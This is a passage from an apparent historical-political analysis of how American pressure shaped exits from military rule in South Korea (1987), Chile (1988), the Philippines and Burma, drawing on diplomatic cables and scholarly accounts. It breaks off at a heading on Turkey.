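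Washington could in principle have influenced these officers as well as Chun, because they depended on American equipment and an American general had operational command of the forces facing the North. But accounts of their reluctance attribute it to Kwangju, years before Reagan wrote his letter. No South Korean commander is known to have said that he opposed martial law because of what the Americans might do.

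The army was also divided. A few days after the cancelled broadcast, an unnamed State Department official told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that some of Chun's colleagues certainly believed he had "caved in too quickly" by agreeing to meet opposition leaders. Soft-liners were dominant, but they still faced opposition from hard-liners.

Seoul was due to host the Olympic Games in September 1988, and the government had made them a symbol of the country's success. It could have lost the Games if soldiers had been shown on television shooting students. According to Turk, the Americans were "making noises" that Los Angeles, which had hosted the Games in 1984, could do so again. If he is right, the Olympics were partly an instrument of American pressure. But other countries and the Olympic authorities could have concluded without Washington that the Games should move, so not all of the restraint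 the Games placed on the government should be counted as American influence.

Lee writes that the struggles of the South Korean people were "primarily responsible" for the breakthrough, but also that the American role was "no less crucial". These claims are hard to reconcile. Both could have been necessary, as in the choice model, without contributing equally. By 19 June the protests had exhausted the police and unsettled the army, while the American contribution that day was a letter and a conversation.

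### Sigur's visit and Roh's declaration

Cancelling martial law did not give South Koreans a direct election. The White House kept its pressure on Chun fairly quiet. On the day Lilley delivered the letter, Reagan refused to say whether he had written one, though his spokesman said the administration had urged restraint and talks (Los Angeles Times, *‘Concerned’ U.S. Urges Seoul to Meet Protests With Restraint, Talks*, 1987).

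Sigur flew to Seoul the following week and met Chun, Roh and both opposition leaders. In a statement at the White House on 26 June, held in the Reagan Library's *Korea (06/19/1987)*, he called for the release of political prisoners and an end to preventive arrests and house arrest, and said that "military steps offer no solution". This was a much plainer public warning than his February speech, but he asked only for "real compromise" and did not say how the country should elect its president.

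That omission was deliberate. On the same day Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, wrote to a lawyer who wanted a tougher line. He said the United States could not tell Koreans "what specific arrangements are right or wrong for them" (Reagan Library, *Korea (06/20/1987 - 07/01/1987)*). Adesnik and McFaul say that Sigur had been trying to get Chun to accept a direct election. He may have done so in private, but Washington's written position was firm only about the use of troops and remained vague about a direct election.

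On 29 June Roh went on television and accepted the opposition's main demand, a direct presidential election. He also proposed a pardon for Kim Dae-jung, the release of most political prisoners and a freer press, and said he would resign from all his posts if the plan was rejected. The next morning he took the plan to Chun with a letter of resignation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ruling Party Backs Korea Reforms* (1987). If Chun's later account is true, he had already approved the plan and the visit was staged. Chun publicly accepted the plan soon afterwards.

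Roh spoke of the approaching Olympics and the disgrace of being mocked by the world. He did not mention the United States, but that is poor evidence that American pressure had no effect, because a nationalist politician would hardly have told voters that he was giving in to foreigners. *Unbuilding from the Inside* (O'Brien 2016) treats Roh's own leadership as one of the things that started the transition, which is fair as long as it allows for his self-interest.

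Roh expected to win. Turk recalls that Roh and Chun were "pretty certain" the two Kims would be unable to agree on a single candidate. Both Kims did run in December, and they split more than half the vote between them, which let Roh, a general from Chun's own group, win with 37 per cent.

This made conceding less risky. For the ruler in the earlier example, who thinks repression has a 60 per cent chance of working and faces no outside penalty, staying is worth 40. Suppose that leaving is worth 55 if his chosen successor wins the election and only 5 if his opponents do. With an even chance of victory, leaving is worth 30 and he stays. If a split opposition raises the chance of victory to 75 per cent, leaving is worth 42.5 and he gives way without foreign pressure. The numbers are again only illustrative, but the example suggests that US pressure is less necessary to explain the concession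 of 29 June than the retreat of 19 June, when Chun was apparently ready to do without an election.

Nobody knows what the generals would have done if they had expected to lose. Turk told Asia Times that he would reveal some details of that only "if we are in a bar together". In September 1987 a South Korean minister assured Sigur that the military would not intervene, according to the title of a cable that Lee cites, but Roh won, so the assurance was never tested. Roh's victory did not protect Chun permanently. A South Korean court sentenced him to death in 1996 for the coup and the Kwangju killings, though he later received a pardon.

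### Whether American policy had changed since 1980

The main objection to crediting Washington with Chun's retreat in 1987 is that its policy had been much the same in 1980. Both times it told Chun privately that it disapproved of repression, and it never said that it would withdraw its troops. US policy therefore cannot by itself explain why Chun crushed his opponents in 1980 but gave way in 1987.

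The objection is right about the troops but less so about the message. Muskie's 1980 instruction treated the American commitment to defend South Korea as firm even though Chun was abusing it, but Reagan's letter, as Dunlop describes it, warned that cancelling the election would strain the alliance. The threat was still vague. Asked what Washington would have done if Chun had cancelled it anyway, Turk said it was "hard to say", although it might have demanded that Chun and Roh step down. But a ruler who depends on an ally for his country's defence may worry even about a vague threat. The timing was also better in 1987, when Lilley could object to a particular speech about ten hours before it was due, whereas the 1980 complaint followed the killings.

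The president applying the pressure had also changed. Carter's failed attempt to withdraw US troops had given Chun grounds to discount his displeasure. Reagan had welcomed Chun to the White House in 1981 and promised to keep the troops in South Korea. Chun could not easily dismiss a warning from him as the work of a hostile administration, especially a year after Reagan's aides had told Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines to step down. Reagan's earlier friendliness may have made the 1987 warning more effective, though probably not by design. It also helped Chun stay in power for the six years in between.

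Broad protest and the North Korean threat do not easily explain why 1987 differed from 1980, since neither was new. *If At First You Don't Succeed* describes unions, students, churches and the parliamentary opposition already uniting against Park in 1979. The position of the ruler and his army, however, had changed. In 1980 Chun was a rising general with officers eager to follow him. By 1987 he had publicly promised to leave within months, the army remembered Kwangju with distaste, and the Olympics gave the whole government something to lose.

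These changes answer the objection but somewhat weaken the case for American influence. If the warning worked in 1987 because the army was already reluctant and Chun was on his way out, it worked only on a ruler who was close to giving way. Carlucci seems to have shared this view. When Stephen Solarz, a congressman who had long followed South Korea, sent him an article that credited the South Korean people first, Carlucci replied that they did deserve the credit and that bipartisan support in America "can only help".

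## American pressure on Chile, 1979 to 1990

The Chilean regime's own constitution required the 1988 plebiscite, as Kornbluh (2013) points out in *Oscars*, a commentary on declassified American documents. Pinochet did not hold it at Washington's request, though the opening captions of the Chilean film *No* (2012) attribute the vote to international pressure. He had pushed the constitution through in 1980, and it made him president for eight years from March 1981. Before his term ended, the commanders of the armed forces had to name a candidate for another eight years, whom voters could only accept or reject.

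American pressure therefore cannot explain why Chile held the vote. It may help explain why the vote was honest enough for Pinochet to lose, and why he accepted defeat even though he had reportedly said a few days before the vote, "I am not leaving, no matter what."

### What the sanctions cost

In September 1976 a car bomb in Washington killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean foreign minister living in exile, and Ronni Moffitt, his American colleague. Chile's secret police had organised the attack. In 1978 the Chilean government handed over one of the men responsible, but in October 1979 its Supreme Court refused to extradite three officers, including Manuel Contreras, the former head of the secret police.

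President Carter responded that November by stopping the last deliveries of arms Chile had already ordered, withdrawing the American military mission and cutting the embassy's staff. He also ended government credit for exports to Chile and government insurance for American investors there. Foreign commercial banks were lending freely to Chile at the time, so the regime could easily replace the credit.

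Reagan restored the export credits within weeks of taking office in 1981, and his officials soon began voting for development loans to Chile. His ambassador to the United Nations, Jeane Kirkpatrick, visited Santiago that August and called for fully normal relations. According to Adesnik and McFaul, she and other officials then lobbied Congress to lift its restrictions on aid. Congress would allow arms sales again only if the president certified that Chile had improved its human rights record and was cooperating on the Letelier case. No president made that certification while Pinochet governed.

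American policy changed after Chile's economy collapsed in 1982 and mass protests began the following year. Writing in Time, Morris Morley and Chris McGillion, historians of US-Chilean relations, say that State Department officials decided in 1983 and 1984 that a return to civilian rule might serve American interests better. Most of Latin America was moving towards elections, and Pinochet's refusal to follow seemed to be strengthening the Chilean left. George Shultz, the secretary of state, gradually won the argument inside the administration.

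The clearest success of economic pressure came in 1985. Chile had been under a state of siege since the previous November, and American officials indicated that they would not support new development loans while it lasted. Pinochet lifted it in June, and the United States then backed lending by the World Bank. But he kept other emergency powers and declared a new state of siege in September 1986 after guerrillas tried to kill him. Like Chun when he spared Kim Dae-jung, Pinochet had made a concession that did not threaten his hold on office.

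| Date | American step | What it withheld | Cost to the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Congress banned arms sales | American weapons and spare parts | Inconvenient; Chile bought elsewhere |
| November 1979 | Carter's response to the extradition ruling | Export credit, investor insurance, military ties | Small, because banks were lending freely |
| First half of 1985 | Threat not to support loans during the state of siege | Development loans that Chile badly needed | Potentially large; Pinochet lifted the siege |
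| November 1986 | Abstention on a World Bank loan of $250 million | Nothing, because the loan passed | None directly |
| December 1987 | Suspension of tariff preferences and investor insurance | Duty-free entry for some goods | Small; copper, the main export, did not depend on it |

The abstention in 1986 shows the limits of the loan votes. The United States had only about a fifth of the votes at the World Bank, so it could not defeat a loan unless other governments joined it. To stop the lending, American officials would have had to lobby the Europeans and the Japanese. Morley and McGillion call the economic pressures "largely symbolic", which fits every step in the table except the threat of 1985.

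The United States could have done far more damage to Chile's economy than it did. In March 1989, after the plebiscite, American inspectors found traces of cyanide in two Chilean grapes, and the US government kept Chilean fruit out of the country for several days. Exporters estimated their losses at hundreds of millions of dollars. The ban was a food-safety measure, but it cost Chile more than any political sanction the United States imposed in the 1980s.

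Reagan's officials held back partly because they admired Pinochet's free-market economy, which Ambassador Harry Barnes continued to praise in public. Reagan himself was slow to turn against Pinochet. According to an archivist's catalogue entry for the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *National Security Council Minutes*, Reagan suggested inviting Pinochet on a state visit. Shultz objected that "he has done monstrous things". American votes at the United Nations were also inconsistent. Between 1986 and 1988, by Adesnik and McFaul's count, the administration supported five resolutions critical of Pinochet's human rights record, abstained on three and opposed one. Pinochet therefore had good reason to doubt that Washington would ever punish him severely.

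### Barnes and the "No" campaign

Barnes arrived in November 1985 with instructions to promote "the orderly restoration of democracy as speedily as possible". Kornbluh (2023), in *The American Ambassador Who Helped Stop a Coup in Chile*, adds that he was supposed to limit the influence of the Communist Party. When he presented his credentials, Barnes told Pinochet that more democracy was the best cure for democracy's ills. Pinochet came to despise him and barred him from the presidential palace.

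In July 1986 Barnes attended the funeral of Rodrigo Rojas, a teenager living in the United States whom a Chilean army patrol had set on fire during a protest. Police attacked the procession with tear gas and water cannon, and the regime accused Barnes of inciting a riot. American intelligence officers later reported that Pinochet was considering expelling him. His attendance showed officers and opposition politicians that the embassy no longer supported Pinochet.

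Many of Pinochet's opponents doubted they should take part in the plebiscite, because registering to vote seemed to mean accepting his constitution. Barnes and other Americans encouraged them to register and work together. Elliott Abrams, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America, and Tom Harkin, a Democratic senator, personally urged the opposition parties to unite. On 2 February 1988 fourteen parties announced a joint campaign for a "No" vote, and others joined later.

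The National Democratic Institute, which is linked to the US Democratic Party, gave about $1.6 million for voter registration and education, opinion polls, media consultants and a parallel vote count. Frank Greer, a Washington political consultant, travelled to Chile at least six times in 1987 and 1988 and helped design the television advertisements. His firm wrote a 194-page manual for the registration drive, with a plan that covered individual precincts. His colleague Annie Burns trained the organisers in Santiago.

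That sum was about 22 cents per registered voter. It paid for things that the opposition could not easily get in a dictatorship, such as reliable polls, but Chilean volunteers did nearly all the work. Genaro Arriagada, who directed the campaign, has objected that the film leaves out the volunteers' registration drives, surveys and poll-watching. Accounts that overstate the role of the American consultants neglect the same work.

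Registration was central because it was voluntary, although voting was compulsory for anyone who registered. Official returns show about 7.25 million votes from 7.4 million registered voters, a turnout of 98 per cent. Kornbluh applies that figure to "eligible" Chileans, but roughly eight million people were old enough to vote, so turnout among all adults was nearer 90 per cent.

American diplomats also pressed for fair rules. In December 1987 Reagan and Shultz publicly called for Chile to allow freedom of assembly and access to television, and to end emergency powers, well before the vote. The regime lifted the last states of emergency in August 1988 and gave each side 15 minutes of free television time a night. Kornbluh attributes the television time to both internal and external pressure. The opposition's slot aired at eleven at night and became the country's most popular programme.

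Another safeguard came from Chile's own constitutional court, which the constitution had created. In 1985, two months before Barnes reached Santiago, its judges ruled that an independent electoral tribunal must oversee the plebiscite. Barros argues in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, which draws on the junta's secret minutes, that institutions like this court prevented the regime from deciding the result by itself.

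Pinochet tried to use the foreign help his opponents received against them. He denounced "Yanqui imperialism", and newspapers that supported him called the American ambassador "Dirty Harry". The tactic may have won him some votes, but it was awkward for a general who had come to power with American encouragement.

### Four days of warnings

On 29 September, six days before the vote, Barnes sent Washington a cable, *The Chilean Plebiscite* (U.S. Embassy in Santiago, 1988), in which he predicted a modest victory for the "No" and expected the armed forces to respect it. He thought both sides still expected to win, so neither was seriously planning anything desperate. He considered a self-coup unlikely but possible, and sent Washington a draft statement in case Pinochet seized power.

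The next day he warned of an "imminent possibility of government staged coup" after new information came from several people inside the Chilean military. According to the National Security Archive (2018), one of them, Brigadier General Jorge Zincke, indirectly passed word of the plot to a Chilean election-monitoring group, which immediately told the embassy.

Barnes described Pinochet's plan in a report to Abrams. Pinochet would let the vote proceed if the "Yes" was winning, use fraud and coercion if the race was close, and use violence to stop the process if the "No" was clearly ahead. His closest advisers now realised that he would probably lose, so Barnes thought violence the most likely course. The report supports Treisman's view that Pinochet called the vote expecting to win, and shows that he did not intend to accept defeat.

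According to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chile* (1988), a summary dated 4 October, Pinochet's supporters would stage violence in the hope that the radical left would retaliate. The security forces would then step in, cite damage to polling places and declare an emergency, and the government would suspend the vote indefinitely.

American officials spread their warnings widely:

| Date | Warning |
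|---|---|
| 2 October | The State Department called in the Chilean ambassador in Washington |
| By 3 October | Barnes, American officers in Washington and the US military command for Latin America, and British officials contacted the Chilean military |
| 3 October | The State Department said publicly that it feared Chile planned to cancel the plebiscite or annul the result |
| 4 October | Barnes gave the foreign minister, Ricardo García, details of the plot |

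Officials also sent formal protests to the interior ministry, the army, the junta and Pinochet himself, and the CIA's station chief had orders to warn the secret police. According to the talking points, the plan would "seriously damage relations with the United States". The threat included no specific penalty, so it was about as vague as Reagan's letter to Chun.

Reagan learned of the British approach on the evening of 3 October, when he read the U.S. State Department's *Plan to Disrupt Chile's Plebiscite* (1988). Margaret Thatcher's government was friendly to Pinochet, and Chile's air force had quietly helped Britain in the Falklands war of 1982 and bought British aircraft. Britain therefore had something to withhold from Chilean officers, whereas the United States had stopped selling them arms twelve years earlier. The memorandum describes the British messages only as expressions of concern.

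Barnes told García on 4 October that senior army generals had revealed the plan. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Minister Garcia-Ambassador Barnes Discussion* (1988) records him saying that the regime would decide early the next afternoon whether to go ahead, and that if the left did not cause enough trouble, the secret police would cause more. He insisted this was no bluff, and García seemed to believe him.

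These details may have damaged the plan more than the threat did. The plan depended on Chileans and foreigners believing that the left had started the violence. Once Washington described the plot publicly, fewer people would have believed that, and officers who joined in could no longer expect to hide their part. In the choice model, the warnings made repression less likely to succeed and raised the penalties for attempting it.

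The officers who leaked the plan also deserve some of the credit, because without them American officials would have had nothing specific to say. The officers may have wanted the Americans to pressure Pinochet because they could not safely do so themselves.

### The night of 5 October

Voting day passed without the violence Barnes had feared. This is the best evidence that the warnings had an effect, since the regime was supposed to decide that afternoon whether to disrupt the vote. But the left also stayed calm, which gave Pinochet no pretext for disrupting it, and no available document explains why the secret police did not create one.

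In the evening the government announced that the "Yes" was ahead and then stopped its hourly reports. The opposition's early figures showed the "No" leading by 62 per cent to 37. A military informant later told the CIA that the government had delayed the results to provoke the opposition, call its own supporters out to celebrate a false victory, and bring in the army when the two sides clashed. The informant said the plan failed when the Carabineros, Chile's national police, refused an order to lift their cordon against demonstrations in central Santiago.

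The government had also stopped sending official results to the other members of the junta. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite* (1988), they had to rely on figures from the "No" campaign. American money had helped pay for the parallel count, and this may be where that money mattered most, because commanders who knew that Pinochet had lost were much harder to deceive.

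They met Pinochet at the palace at about one in the morning. On his way in, General Fernando Matthei, the air force commander, told reporters that the "No" seemed to have won. He said this to limit Pinochet's options. Inside, the interior minister argued that 43 per cent was really a victory. Pinochet was furious. He produced a document giving him extraordinary powers and spoke of having the armed forces seize the capital.

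Matthei refused to sign. Pinochet asked again, and Matthei replied that Pinochet had had his chance as the official candidate and lost. General Rodolfo Stange of the Carabineros and General Humberto Gordon, the army's representative on the junta, also refused. In the final count, the "No" received 54.7 per cent of the vote and the "Yes" 43 per cent.

The agency marked this report as unevaluated, and its information dates from three weeks after the meeting. It relays Matthei's description of his mission as defusing a bomb, so it may flatter him. It also doesn't record how Admiral José Toribio Merino of the navy answered, although Kornbluh writes that all of them refused. Still, the reports from before and after the vote are consistent, and Pinochet probably tried to overturn the result.

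### Why the commanders refused

American warnings did not persuade Pinochet, who heard them through several channels and asked for emergency powers anyway. If the warnings saved the result, they did so by influencing the men around him.

Nothing in the account of the meeting suggests that anyone mentioned the United States. Matthei and Stange had already discussed whether Pinochet might try to overturn a "No". On 29 September, before the warnings began, Barnes expected the armed forces to accept defeat because they wanted legitimacy for the system they had built. In the summary of 4 October, analysts likewise expected the other commanders to resist because of their commitment to the constitution. American officials' predictions therefore suggest that the commanders would probably have refused even without a warning.

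The junta's rules help explain why the commanders' refusal mattered. Pinochet had become president in 1974, but Barros shows that the junta kept the power to make laws and in the same period adopted a unanimity rule, which gave each service a veto. When Pinochet later tried to combine executive and legislative power, the navy and air force commanders stopped him, and the constitution of 1980 preserved their position. In 1988 he was asking them to give up a power they had defended for more than a decade.

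Rinke and Kressel (2022), in *How Augusto Pinochet's Constitution Came into Existence*, instead describe the constitution as a design for indefinite dictatorship. Pinochet may have intended that, but the rules could still have bound him in practice. The document he brought to the meeting suggests they did, since a ruler with complete control would not have needed his colleagues' signatures.

Rules alone would not have stopped Pinochet if the army had been willing to act. It was by far the largest service, and the American analysts thought he might ignore the other commanders if he was sure of its full support. He could not be sure of it, because most army officers had indicated that they would respect a "No" vote unless there was massive violence, and even Gordon turned him down.

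The commanders also had little to gain from a self-coup. Even after the plebiscite defeat, the junta would remain in office until March 1990, and the constitution, which protected the armed forces, would stay in force. If the commanders had overturned it, they would have risked bloodshed, isolation abroad and a stronger radical left, mainly for Pinochet's benefit. Matthei had earlier made it known that he preferred a civilian candidate.

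Foreign pressure could have added to these reasons, since several hundred observers were in the country and the analysts expected them to magnify the outcry if Pinochet stopped the vote. But the commanders' rules and interests are enough to explain their refusal. The warnings more plausibly discouraged the lower-ranking officers and secret policemen who would have had to stage the violence.

### The threat of prosecution

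American pressure over the Letelier case gave some officers a reason to keep the military in power. In May 1988 the CIA reported growing resolve in parts of the army to prevent a civilian government. Officers had a "great fear" that civilians would help the United States pursue the Letelier case and other abuses. The choice model predicts this effect when a ruler's supporters can escape trial only by staying in power.

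The Letelier case was especially threatening because the regime's 1978 amnesty, at US insistence, did not cover it. Officers who had tortured or killed Chileans in the first years after the coup could hope that the amnesty would still protect them under a civilian government, but it gave no protection to those responsible for the Washington bombing. Contreras went to prison for the murder in 1995.

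The case also hurt Pinochet's standing among other officers. In early 1987 Major Armando Fernández, one of the three men Chile had refused to extradite, gave himself up in Washington and described Pinochet's part in the cover-up. That October Shultz told Reagan in *Pinochet and the Letelier-Moffitt Murders* that the CIA had "convincing evidence" that Pinochet had personally ordered the killings. The agency also concluded that he would be unable to ease the military's concern about the damage to its reputation.

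The same investigation therefore probably hardened officers who feared trial and made Pinochet less useful to those who did not. Nobody has measured which group was larger. By October most army officers seem to have been ready to accept defeat, so either only a minority shared the fear reported in May or other concerns outweighed it.

### What Pinochet kept

On the evening after the vote, Pinochet appeared on television in uniform, having worn civilian clothes for a month. He told Chileans that they had rejected only a candidate and that the constitutional timetable still stood (Barros, 2002, *Military Dictatorship and Constitutionalism in Chile*). He remained president for another seventeen months.

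Washington did not try to shorten that period or to remove Pinochet from the army. Morley and McGillion argue that it asked the junta for only mild changes while demanding major concessions from the opposition, including acceptance of the 1980 constitution and of the military's demand for an amnesty. This approach was unjust to the regime's victims, but it made it safer for the officers to give up power. It may have done more than the trade sanctions to secure their consent, although it worked against the pressure for justice in the Letelier case.

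The government and the opposition negotiated changes to the constitution in 1989, and voters approved them that July. Patricio Aylwin, a Christian Democrat, won the presidential election in December and took office on 11 March 1990. He could not dismiss the commanders of the armed forces, and the outgoing regime had appointed enough senators to block many reforms.

Barnes had foreseen much of this in his cable of 29 September 1988, when he listed command of the army among the advantages Pinochet would still have after losing. Pinochet kept that command until March 1998 and then took a seat in the Senate for life. British police arrested him in London seven months later, at the request of a Spanish judge.

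## Comparisons with the Philippines, Burma, Turkey and Panama

American officials warned both Chun and Pinochet, and both men gave way, but two successes are weak evidence of how often such warnings work. Suppose twenty dictators face mass protest, the United States presses ten of them, and three of those ten leave office. If three of the ten it did not press also leave, the pressure has made no difference to how many left. A historian who studied only the three who left after American pressure would still find a warning, worried generals and a late change of mind in each case, and could wrongly conclude that the pressure worked.

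Governments also choose whom to press. They often abandon a friendly dictator only when he is about to fall anyway, which makes pressure look more effective than it is. But because they save their harshest sanctions for rulers who have ignored milder measures, sanctions look less effective than they are. Detailed evidence about a single decision can avoid some of this bias. If Chun dropped martial law because of what Lilley told him, that remains true even if many other rulers ignored American ambassadors. But a government cannot use that evidence to predict what will happen the next time it sends a warning.

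The Philippines, Burma, Turkey and Panama are useful comparisons because outsiders acted so differently in each during the same decade. The United States eased Ferdinand Marcos out of power in the Philippines, had almost nothing to threaten Burma's generals with, largely left Turkey's generals alone, and tried nearly everything short of war against Manuel Noriega of Panama before invading. These countries are not a random sample either, but in two of them the rulers did not give way.

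### Marcos and the flight to Hawaii

Marcos's fall is a useful comparison because he depended heavily on the United States, which also gave him refuge. It was not strictly a military exit, since he was an elected president who declared martial law in 1972 and kept power with the army's help.

The Philippines had the most important American bases in the Pacific, and a 1983 base agreement brought Marcos $900 million in aid over five years. That August, government security men shot the opposition leader Benigno Aquino as he returned from exile. Reagan, a friend of the Marcoses since the late 1960s, cancelled a visit but did not break with them. Some of his officials went further. According to Adesnik and McFaul, Paul Wolfowitz, then in charge of East Asian policy at the State Department, argued that the bases would be safer if Washington had the goodwill of Filipinos than if it supported a government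 they despised. The ambassador, Michael Armacost, attended Aquino's funeral although Marcos had told him not to.

More than 100,000 volunteers gained practice in watching polls during the 1984 parliamentary election, in which the opposition won about a third of the seats. Late in 1985 Marcos announced on American television that he would hold an early presidential election. He probably expected his divided opponents to lose, but with the American embassy's encouragement they united behind Aquino's widow, Corazon. Nearly half a million monitors turned out for the vote in February 1986. An American delegation that included Senators Richard Lugar and John Kerry was among those who reported massive fraud, but Marcos declared himself the winner.

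Reagan then told a press conference that both sides might have cheated. He corrected himself four days later, but Adesnik and McFaul think Marcos had already concluded that the White House would not support the opposition.

A revolt within Marcos's own forces decided the outcome. It began on 22 February, when the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and the deputy chief of staff, General Fidel Ramos, rebelled, and huge crowds surrounded their camps to protect them. Marcos sent armoured vehicles towards the crowds but would not order the mass killing needed to get them through. The White House publicly warned him that American military aid could not continue if he used it against the rebels. Reagan would not tell Marcos to leave, so his close friend Senator Paul Laxalt did so by telephone. American helicopters took Marcos from the palace on 25 February, and an air force jet flew him to Hawaii.

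By the night of Laxalt's call, Marcos had very little power left. If the ruler in the choice model thinks repression has only a 20 per cent chance of working, trying to stay is worth 20 − 40 = −20 even without a foreign penalty, and almost any safe exile is better. Adesnik and McFaul suggest that silence from Washington might have encouraged him to fight on, which is possible, though probably not for long. The warning about military aid came earlier, when the armour was still a threat, and stated a penalty for a particular act. It is therefore more likely than the call to have influenced him, but the crowds in front of the tanks were also deterring that act.

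Exile was a well-designed reward because it required little of Washington, went to the ruler personally and was available the same night, so Marcos did not have to wait years for a promise to be kept. His family later claimed that he had expected to fly to his home province, in which case exile was not entirely his choice. It also did not protect him from prosecution in the United States. A federal grand jury in New York indicted him and his wife for racketeering in October 1988, and he died in Honolulu the next year without standing trial.

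After the transition, the United States also helped protect President Aquino's government, which Filipino officers tried several times to overthrow. During the most serious attempt, in December 1989, American jets from Clark Air Base flew over rebel positions to keep the rebels' aircraft on the ground. The Community never did anything comparable for Spain.

### The case for pressing allies

Adesnik and McFaul argue from the cases of the Philippines, South Korea and Chile that American power is greatest over friendly dictators, who rely on Washington for legitimacy, arms, aid or protection. They say diplomats underestimate this power because they value stability and overlook how vulnerable the regime is. Diplomats should therefore use close ties to press for reform, start years before the crisis, and have everyone from the president down repeat the same message. They can also guarantee bargains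 that protect the old rulers. When a regime is close to falling, a clear signal that American support has ended may bring it down.

They argue that these three countries became democratic mainly because local movements grew stronger, and that American diplomacy helped "at the margins". This modest claim is plausible, and their suggestion that foreigners should offer departing rulers safety fits the choice model well.

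However, they chose the three countries as successes. Their article also mentions failures, but in those cases, they say, Washington reacted too late (Iran and Nicaragua) or Reagan applied hardly any pressure (South Africa and Taiwan). The article includes no ruler who ignored early, steady pressure. Without such a case, nobody can tell whether early pressure caused the exits or merely preceded them.

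US pressure was not very steady in the successful cases either. Reagan excused Marcos's fraud, stayed mostly quiet about Chun until June 1987 and thought of inviting Pinochet to Washington. If consistency were as important as the article says, pressure should have failed more often in its own three cases. Perhaps pressure would have worked sooner if the president had taken a clearer position, but the article has no comparison that could show this.

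### Burma and the value of a foreign enemy

General Ne Win's army had ruled Burma since 1962. After police violence against students in March 1988, demonstrations spread across the country, and Ne Win resigned in July. His successor, Sein Lwin, had soldiers fire on the huge rallies of 8 August, killing hundreds in Rangoon alone. Sein Lwin held power for less than three weeks. His replacement, Maung Maung, one of the regime's few senior civilians, first offered a referendum on multi-party democracy and later offered elections within three months. The protesters would not accept an election run by the existing government. On 18 September the army took direct control and killed thousands of people as it cleared the streets.

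Outsiders had little leverage over any of this. Burma belonged to no alliance, had tried to live without much foreign help and had few of the ties with America that made Koreans and Filipinos matter in Congress. The United States and Japan suspended aid after the September killings, when the generals had already made their decision. The American programme was small, and Japan, by far the largest donor, resumed some projects within months.

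In *External Threats and Democratization from Military Rule*, Bae gives foreign pressure little weight in explaining the difference between Burma and South Korea. Bae argues that a lasting foreign enemy eases officers' fear of what civilians will do to them, because any government will need an army and only the officers can supply one. The threat from North Korea therefore reassured South Korea's generals in a way that civilian promises could not. Burma's army had no such assurance because it was fighting rebels inside the country, and a new government might sympathise with them or make peace with them.

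The theory makes four predictions about a country with a lasting enemy, and Bae finds support for each:

| Prediction | South Korea, 1987 | Burma, 1988–90 |
|---|---|---|
| The opposition asks less of the army | Kim Dae-jung promised not to prosecute those responsible for Kwangju | Leading democrats rejected any political role for the army; one spokesman brought up the Nuremberg trials |
| The regime is more flexible | It let a committee of all the main parties write the election rules | It refused to step aside before an election |
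| There is less violence | The army stayed in barracks | Soldiers repeatedly fired on crowds |
| The army is more likely to leave | Direct presidential election | Direct military rule |

Chun's regime had sentenced Kim Dae Jung to death, and Kwangju lay in the region that supported him most strongly. Yet during the 1987 campaign Kim said that he had always backed the army's role in national defence and had never favoured cutting its budget. He also said he had opposed American attempts to use South Korea's security to press for democracy. Washington could hardly have threatened to withdraw troops on behalf of the country's best-known dissident when even he rejected such a threat.

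The Burmese evidence is weaker. The spokesman made his remark about Nuremberg after the opposition's landslide in the 1990 election, so it may help to explain why the army ignored that result, but it cannot explain the shootings two years earlier. Aung San Suu Kyi did refuse the army a political role in August 1988, but in a speech that month she also expressed her strong attachment to the armed forces, which her father had founded. Maung Maung's last offer was similar to what the opposition accepted in Seoul, but Burmese protesters had just seen the regime kill hundreds of people and had good reason to think it would cheat. The commitment problem affected both sides, and Bae's theory deals with only the army's side of it.

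### What two countries cannot separate

Bae chose South Korea and Burma because their histories were so alike. Both became independent in 1948, began with elections, had coups in the early 1960s and faced mass protests against military rule within about a year of each other. But they differed in many ways besides the enemies they faced. According to *Exits from Military Rule* (2015), an essay written for Burmese democrats, South Korea was far ahead of Burma in economic development, the strength and unity of its opposition, and engagement with the outside world.

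Bae answers the most obvious rival explanations. South Korea's economy grew by more than 12 per cent a year from 1986 to 1988, while Burma's grew slowly, and growth usually helps dictators survive. This answers the explanation based on growth but not fully the one based on wealth, since a richer society has more newspapers, unions and office workers who can sustain a protest. South Korea also had opposition parties and a legislature. Bae replies that these had existed for years without bringing democracy, and that dictators can use them to buy off opponents. But in June 1987 they gave the regime someone to bargain with, which Maung Maung lacked in Burma.

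Bae dismisses the American alliance as an explanation because US policy had been much the same in 1980. The threat from North Korea had also been much the same, so the objection applies to the theory itself. The threat may have made it easier for the generals to leave once they had other reasons to go, but it cannot explain why they left in 1987. American troops were in South Korea because of the North, so a comparison with a country that had neither the threat nor the alliance cannot show which of them mattered.

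Military rulers facing an enemy can also show restraint without being confident about life after power. A note in Bae's 2019 study of violent transitions cites Lilley's view that South Korea's generals worried the North might exploit disorder. On that account, they held back because a crackdown was dangerous, even if leaving power was dangerous too.

Bae's larger study, *International conflict, military rule, and violent authoritarian breakdown* (2019), gives the theory some support beyond two cases. It argues that military rulers in conflict-prone surroundings give up power with less bloodshed. The estimated chance that a military regime would collapse in a given year with at least one death was 5.8 per cent outside any long-running rivalry with another state and 0.6 per cent within one. But this measure combines how often regimes collapse with how violently they do so, so a junta that stays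 in power also has a low risk of violent collapse. Bae concedes in a note that officers may rally behind the government when they expect a war, which would make a change of regime less likely. The estimate also becomes less certain when the study counts only the bloodier collapses.

Other scholars see foreign enemies as mainly helping dictators. Kim, in *External Territorial Threats and Military Regimes*, argues that threats to a country's territory encourage officers to intervene as guardians of the nation, so government by a group of officers is more likely where such threats are common. In *Linkage & Leverage*, Ooi says that the communist threat let Western allies suspend democratic institutions in the name of security, with little scrutiny from abroad. These claims are compatible with Bae's, because an enemy could make soldiers quicker to take power and also less afraid to return it.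 Pakistan's army has taken power and returned it more than once while facing India.

The theory has most trouble explaining what happened to the Korean generals. In 1995 South Korea passed a special law that set aside the time limit on prosecutions, and prosecutors arrested both Chun and Roh for rebellion, as The Global Observatory's *Myanmar's Transition Echoes of South Korea* (2012) recounts. The essay *Comparing Uprisings in Korea and Burma* credits the people of Kwangju with leading the movement that put the two men in prison. North Korea remained a threat, and the army kept its budget and standing, as the theory predicts, but a general deciding whether to leave power may care at least as much about whether he will go to prison. The leaders of the Greek junta were similarly imprisoned, even though Greece needed an army against Turkey more than ever in 1974.

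### Turkey's generals keep their own timetable

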